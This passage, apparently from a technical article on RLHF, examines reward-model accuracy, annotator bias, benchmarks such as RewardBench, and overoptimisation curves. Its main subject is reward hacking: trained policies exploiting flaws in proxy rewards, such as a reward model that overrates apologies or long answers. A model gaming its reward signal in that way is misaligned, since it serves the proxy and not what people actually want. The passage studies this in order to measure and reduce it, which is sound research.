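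Most recent measurements of cycles are of language models acting as judges, which developers also use to label preference data. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports cycles in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements generally become less consistent as the models it compares get closer in quality, and that a weaker judge is less consistent throughout. Many of these cycles are therefore probably errors on close pairs rather than real preferences. Others may arise as Condorcet's do, since according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's choices can come from several orderings that are each free of cycles but produce cycles when pooled.

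Google DeepMind proposed a remedy called Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a preference model that estimates the probability that people prefer one output to another. Two policies then play a game in which they compete to produce the output that people prefer. The solution is the game's equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing its strategy. In the three-output cycle, this solution returns each output a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution returns a single output exactly when a majority prefers that output to each of the others.

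By symmetry, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy allowed in the game. If the reference policy is allowed and the preference model is correct, the result is safe in terms of win rate. The method also achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible, with or without a KL constraint. It still can't account for how strongly people feel when their choices don't reveal it, so in the example with 60% and 40%, it returns A if everyone chooses consistently.

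### Errors that annotators share

Suppose all annotators like long answers more than they should. They choose according to r*(y) + b(y), where r* is true quality and b is a bonus for length, plus independent random errors. A reward model trained on their choices learns r* + b. More labels reduce the effect of the random errors but leave b unchanged. If b is unrelated to r*, has half its standard deviation, and both are normally distributed, τ is only 0.70 and pairwise accuracy is 85%, even with unlimited data. Best-of-100 with this reward model would still raise true quality by 2.2 standard deviations, but it would also raise the length bonus by 1.1 of its own standard deviations.

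The same applies to any feature that people reward too much, such as agreement with their own opinions or a confident tone. Asking more people about each pair can make the labels worse. If 60% of annotators prefer the worse answer because it is longer, a majority of 11 annotators will choose it 75% of the time. High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are right, because a shared bias also raises agreement.

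Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, scored long answers to questions on nine criteria and fitted a model to predict which answers people preferred in a varied sample of about 5,000 comparisons. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, while factual accuracy had only a moderate one. People may choose well-organised answers without checking the facts, but the automatic scoring may also have measured factual accuracy poorly, or the answers may have differed little in accuracy. Many of the labels came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may reward different things than paid annotators do.

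Some biases are easier to remove than others. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tends to favour whichever answer comes first. If developers randomise the order, this bias affects every answer equally often and acts as random noise. Randomising doesn't help with a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length stays the same wherever it appears. Developers can estimate how much length affects people's choices and subtract that effect from the scores, but longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information. The comparisons alone don't show how much of the effect is bias, so developers need other evidence about true quality, such as experts' checks of the answers' content.

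## Does ranking accuracy measured on a test set hold up when the reward model is optimised?

Test accuracy is often useful for predicting which reward models will do better in best-of-N sampling, but less useful for predicting which will do better in reinforcement learning. Both methods produce outputs that differ from those in the test set, and reward models may rank these new outputs less accurately. The best-supported remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. But these comparisons are expensive, and they measure agreement with annotators rather than with the true objective.

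### What a benchmark accuracy measures

A reward model benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts and answers, with some answers labelled as better than others. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, which converts into τ for the benchmark's own pairs but not for the pairs a developer's policy produces. Benchmark answers often come from many language models, so they tend to vary more than the outputs of a single model. Benchmark builders also prefer pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

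*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, has about 3,000 pairs, many of them with a specific flaw in the worse answer, such as a bug or a false statement. The two answers can also differ in style. In the mathematics part, people wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of step-by-step solutions written by a language model. A reward model that favours short answers could do well on these pairs even if it can't tell correct mathematics from incorrect.

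*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by requiring the reward model, for most of its 1,865 prompts, to score one right answer above three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds only 25% of the time on those prompts. The best reward model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% on average, ranging from 66% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, to 98% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones.

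These scores are not pairwise accuracies. If a reward model ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones on a share a of the prompts, it orders between a and (2 + a)/3 of the right–wrong pairs correctly, because on each remaining prompt it misorders at least one of the three pairs. The same model's 78% in mathematics therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 78% and 93%.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test closer to best-of-N. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from the same language model and checked automatically which ones were correct. Given pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the reward model had to rank the correct one higher. The next table shows how the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did on this test and four others. *Think Twice* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before scoring,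 reports its results on the original *RewardBench*, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | pick the better of two answers | 93.8% |
| *RewardBench 2* | pick the right one of four answers | 75.8% |
| RM-Bench | prefer correct answers despite differences in style | 67.3% |
| RMB | match preference judgements on real users' prompts | 60.2% |
| Test by Frick and colleagues | pick the correct one of two answers from the same model | 56% |

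An accuracy of 93.8% corresponds to a τ of 0.88, and 56% to a τ of 0.12. The best reward model in the test by Frick and colleagues ordered only 69% of the pairs correctly, for a τ of 0.38. Some models did worse than chance on particular subjects. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 88% on *RewardBench*, but when given pairs of one working and one faulty program, it ranked the working one higher only 44% of the time.

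### Does accuracy predict the results of best-of-N?

To study this question, researchers need a true objective they can compute. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models for this purpose. They trained ten models on copies of the same dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of true reward and proxy. For each combination, they measured the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

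With best-of-N, this fraction had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the proxy's accuracy on *RewardBench* pairs. The 90 combinations all come from ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones would be. The errors produced by flipping labels may also be more random than the biases of real reward models.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and used each reward model to select one. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers it selected. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Among the top few models, small differences in accuracy are probably less informative.

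Accuracy seems to predict best-of-N results less well when people want different things. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reward models' accuracy had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-N results. Two older benchmarks adapted to the same purpose reached 0.09. All these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.45, so these results could easily be due to chance.

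A high correlation also doesn't mean that selection is safe, because even if some reward models do better than others, all of them could still do worse than a random choice. Safety has to be checked in the results themselves. Frick and colleagues plotted the share of correct picks against the number of answers, from 1 to 32. Averaged over all subjects, most reward models picked correctly more often when given more answers, but on a set of coding problems, many got worse again as the number grew.

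### Does it predict the results of reinforcement learning?

Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, without a KL penalty. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and results fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

They also varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the better answer was middling and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most informative when the better answer was among the best and the worse one was middling. PPO pushes the policy further, so the order of very good answers matters more.

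Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that language models performed best when trained with reward models of moderate accuracy, rather than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three small T5 models to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and came from different stages of training, with accuracies from about 44% to 77%.

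This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. Chen and colleagues assessed the policies with three other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. They also measured the accuracy of yes-or-no classifications, which doesn't convert into τ. They picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training time, so a moderately accurate model could have come out best partly by chance. On the relevance task, the best reward model gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that reward variance affects training speed.

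Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Nine well-known reward models each scored 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen one. They then trained nine copies of the language model on these pairs, one for each reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely without generating new ones during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models and three unmodified ones.

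| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 0.55 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 0.54 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 0.53 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 0.52 |
| none (original model) | 1178 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 0.49 |
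| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 0.49 |

The win rates follow from the Arena scores, which use the same scale as chess ratings. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including the one that scored 93.8% on *RewardBench*. The resulting Arena scores are too close to the original model's to show that these four did harm, since each score is uncertain by about ten points.

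Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with these results. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. But with only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks more predictive than it is.

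Kendall's τ was one of the measures that failed, with a correlation near zero. This τ compared two rankings of 20 chatbots, one by the reward model's scores and one by people's votes. It doesn't measure how well the reward model orders two answers to the same prompt, which is what training depends on.

In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, more accurate reward models produced better policies only up to a point. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those between 49.8% and 68.5% on *RewardBench 2* all raised the average to about 60, as long as they suited the policy. Reward models often helped much less if they were built from a different version of the language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Several of the most accurate ones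 brought no improvement for this reason. These results use the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how far a policy would have declined with further training.

Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N performance well and PPO performance poorly. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

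### How optimisation changes τ

Selection changes the distribution of outputs, so τ can fall even if the relationship between proxy and true quality stays the same. Suppose both are normally distributed and the proxy orders 75% of the reference policy's pairs correctly. The outputs that best-of-100 returns all have high proxy scores, with a standard deviation only 0.43 times that of the reference policy's scores, so they are harder to tell apart. The proxy orders only about 63% of pairs of these outputs correctly, and τ falls from 0.5 to about 0.25. For best-of-10, the accuracy is 67%.

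This fall in τ is harmless, because in the normal model a larger N always improves true quality on average. With normally distributed scores, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises the average score but doesn't change the spread of the outputs or their correlation with true quality, so τ stays the same.

Harm comes from outputs that the proxy overrates and that selection makes more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose such a model scores every answer with an apology above every answer without one, although the two groups are equally good, and makes no other mistakes. It then misorders half of the pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If 1% of answers contain apologies, the model misorders about 1% of all pairs, and τ is 0.98. If training raises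 the share of answers with apologies to 30%, the model misorders 21% of all pairs, and τ falls to 0.58.

A test set from before training would contain too few apologies to reveal the problem. Drawing test answers from the starting policy isn't enough either. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy predicted PPO results slightly better than with the original *RewardBench* answers (0.65 instead of 0.61), but best-of-N results less well (0.64 instead of 0.75).

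### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure systematically how the true objective changes as optimisation continues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward, as the true objective. It labelled pairs of outputs without random errors, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised each proxy with best-of-N or PPO and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

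They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With the initial policy's average set to zero, the gold reward followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies. After fitting the first curve to data up to N = 1,000, they used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, and the prediction held.

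The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the starting level, at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. For example, if best-of-N peaked at N = 100, its curve would return to zero at about five million draws. This decline is much slower than for the proxy that ranks the worst 1% of outputs on top, which becomes harmful at N = 69. Real reward models may therefore make less damaging errors than their accuracy alone would allow, at least in this experiment.

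In the normal model, best-of-N improves true quality by about 1.3 · r · d standard deviations for any N between 10 and 1,000, where r is the correlation between proxy and true quality. This gain is linear in d, so β = 0. A fall in the gold reward therefore requires errors other than independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data, such as much longer answers.

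Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference to where the gold reward peaked, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

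Accuracy only partly determines the shape of the curve. In the normal model, Wen and colleagues calculate how much of a rise in proxy score is real, given the pairwise accuracy. They solve the equations numerically, but there is a simple formula:

real share = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in proxy score reflects a gain in true reward, and this share rises to 90% at 90% accuracy. In the best-of-N experiments, some proxies behaved roughly like this, and the true reward hardly fell. When a reward model trained on data with 15% of its labels flipped served as the true objective, the true reward eventually fell with almost every proxy, even though the proxies were about as accurate as before.

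Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts overoptimisation better. They took 14 public reward models and drew up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. For each reward model, they fitted curves like those of Gao and colleagues, one for the proxy's score and one for the share of correct solutions. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the curve for the true objective, and compared it with accuracy on 16 test sets. The next table gives r², the share of variation in overoptimisation that each test score explains, for two policies.

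| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r², maths model | r², general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| one by a person | one by GPT-4 without RLHF (as in *RewardBench*) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| one by GPT-4o in three styles | one by GPT-4o in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| one by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | one by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| three by random models | three by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

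In the last row, a reward model passes only if it scores all three correct solutions above all three incorrect ones. Ordinary pairwise accuracy on the same solutions was a weaker predictor (0.89 and 0.71). The stricter rule may work better because it resembles best-of-N, where a single overrated answer can lead to a wrong selection.

Wen and colleagues likewise found that testing with more answers per prompt helps predict the results of PPO. With five answers instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and those results rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Kendall's τ on the five answers correlated slightly better with the results, at 0.69.

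A test that predicts overoptimisation very well isn't always the best predictor of results. Kim and colleagues found that one test design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, compared with 83% for another design. Their experiments cover only mathematics, where people agree on which answers are correct.

An average true score can also hide harm. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained with a reward model that judges images. The robots' success rate rose during training, but so did the rate of one kind of failure. The reward model's overall test results hid its errors on exactly the cases that training made more common.

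### New labels on current outputs

The obvious response is to collect new preferences whenever the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators.

1. The current policy, a small language model with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold reward model labels the better one.
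2. A new proxy learns from the labels.
3. PPO trains the policy on the new proxy for 6,000 steps.

After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL divergence. The best method trained each new proxy on all labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its original version in every round.

Part of this gain comes from having four times as many labels. But the gold reward also held up much better when the fourth proxy was trained on only the latest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round. New labels therefore help both by adding to the total and by covering the outputs that training produces. The benefit may be smaller for commercial reward models, which are trained on far more data and so start out more accurate.

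Most methods improved little after the third round. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If α and β stay constant and k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, their formula gives a gain of

β · d · log k

over a single round. The second round adds 0.69 · βd, the third 0.41 · βd and the fourth 0.29 · βd.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the approach that worked worst in the simulation. A policy that had learned to exploit the first proxy produced less varied outputs, and later rounds couldn't repair it. Starting each round from a mixture of old and new policies worked better but didn't fix the most badly affected runs. Always restarting from the original policy avoided the problem, but it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Shorter rounds might make restarts unnecessary, since a policy that stops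 before its peak has less to unlearn.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. The difference between them shrank from round to round, but within each round it grew again at high KL divergence. This is evidence that the proxy becomes less reliable on the trained policy's outputs, but it doesn't measure τ, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still order the outputs differently.

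### Remedies without new labels

In principle, developers can estimate accuracy on the new outputs by reweighting the old test pairs. Each pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to produce its two outputs than the reference policy was. The estimate becomes very noisy when a few pairs get most of the weight. For best-of-N, n pairs from the reference policy are worth only about

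n / (N²/(2N − 1))²

pairs from the selected outputs. A set of 10,000 labelled pairs is therefore worth about 1,900 for N = 4, 360 for N = 10 and 4 for N = 100. Reweighting the training data has the same weakness. Neither can help with outputs that don't occur in the old data at all.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends training several reward models and combining their scores. A cautious rule is to use the lowest score, so that an output does well only if every reward model rates it highly. This helps if the models make different mistakes on unfamiliar outputs, but not if they have all learned the same bias from the same annotators.

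In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the ensemble consisted of the proxies from successive rounds. With small proxies, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest proxy alone. With proxies about twice as large, using either the average or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling all labels. But the ensemble requires running several reward models during training, and each still needed new labels.

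Another approach is to limit how far the policy may move. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher than without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues did find that a penalty raised the true reward above that of the reference policy. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on training reward models, notes that such limits often prevent some of the possible improvement. The best limit depends on the reward model's errors, so developers need some measure of true quality during training to find it.

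*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes using the policy's internal states to adjust the reward model during training. In its experiments, overoptimised answers produced different internal states from normal ones, so these states could serve as a warning. But they don't show which of two unfamiliar answers people would prefer.

### What it costs to measure τ again

lq-CMA-ES evaluates at least one new candidate truly in every generation. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the policy went through 6,000 training steps between one batch of labels and the next. A reward model can therefore become unreliable long before anyone measures it again.

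Human comparisons also provide less information than true values of f. lq-CMA-ES computes τ from 15 evaluations, which give 105 pairs, whereas 15 human comparisons give only 15. A developer needs about 800 independent comparisons to measure a pairwise accuracy of about 75% to within 3 percentage points, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.06 in τ. Label noise also lowers the measured τ, unless the developer can correct for it.

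A developer who only wants to know whether the current policy is better than the reference policy can compare their outputs directly. If people prefer the new policy in 55% of 270 comparisons, the developer can be about 95% confident that its win rate among such people is above ½. Ranking several similar policies takes more comparisons. Frick and colleagues needed about 2,000 votes per model to determine each Arena score to within ten points, or about 1.4 percentage points of win rate. The voting took six days, and they limited the experiment to nine reward models because of the cost.

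This expense is why Gao, Wen, Wolf and their colleagues all replaced people with a reward model. Their experiments show what happens when a proxy differs from the source of its labels. The experiments don't cover the difference between those labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

New labels don't remove that difference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so they tend to fail in the same cases. In the earlier example, the annotators' preference for long answers limits the true τ to 0.70, but a τ measured against enough new labels from the same people would be close to 1.

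The experiment by Frick and colleagues gives weak evidence of this. When they adjusted the Arena scores for answer style, accuracy on human votes predicted the results slightly less well, while accuracy on verified answers predicted them as well as before. Verifying answers automatically is the closest equivalent to evaluating f again, but it is possible only for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.
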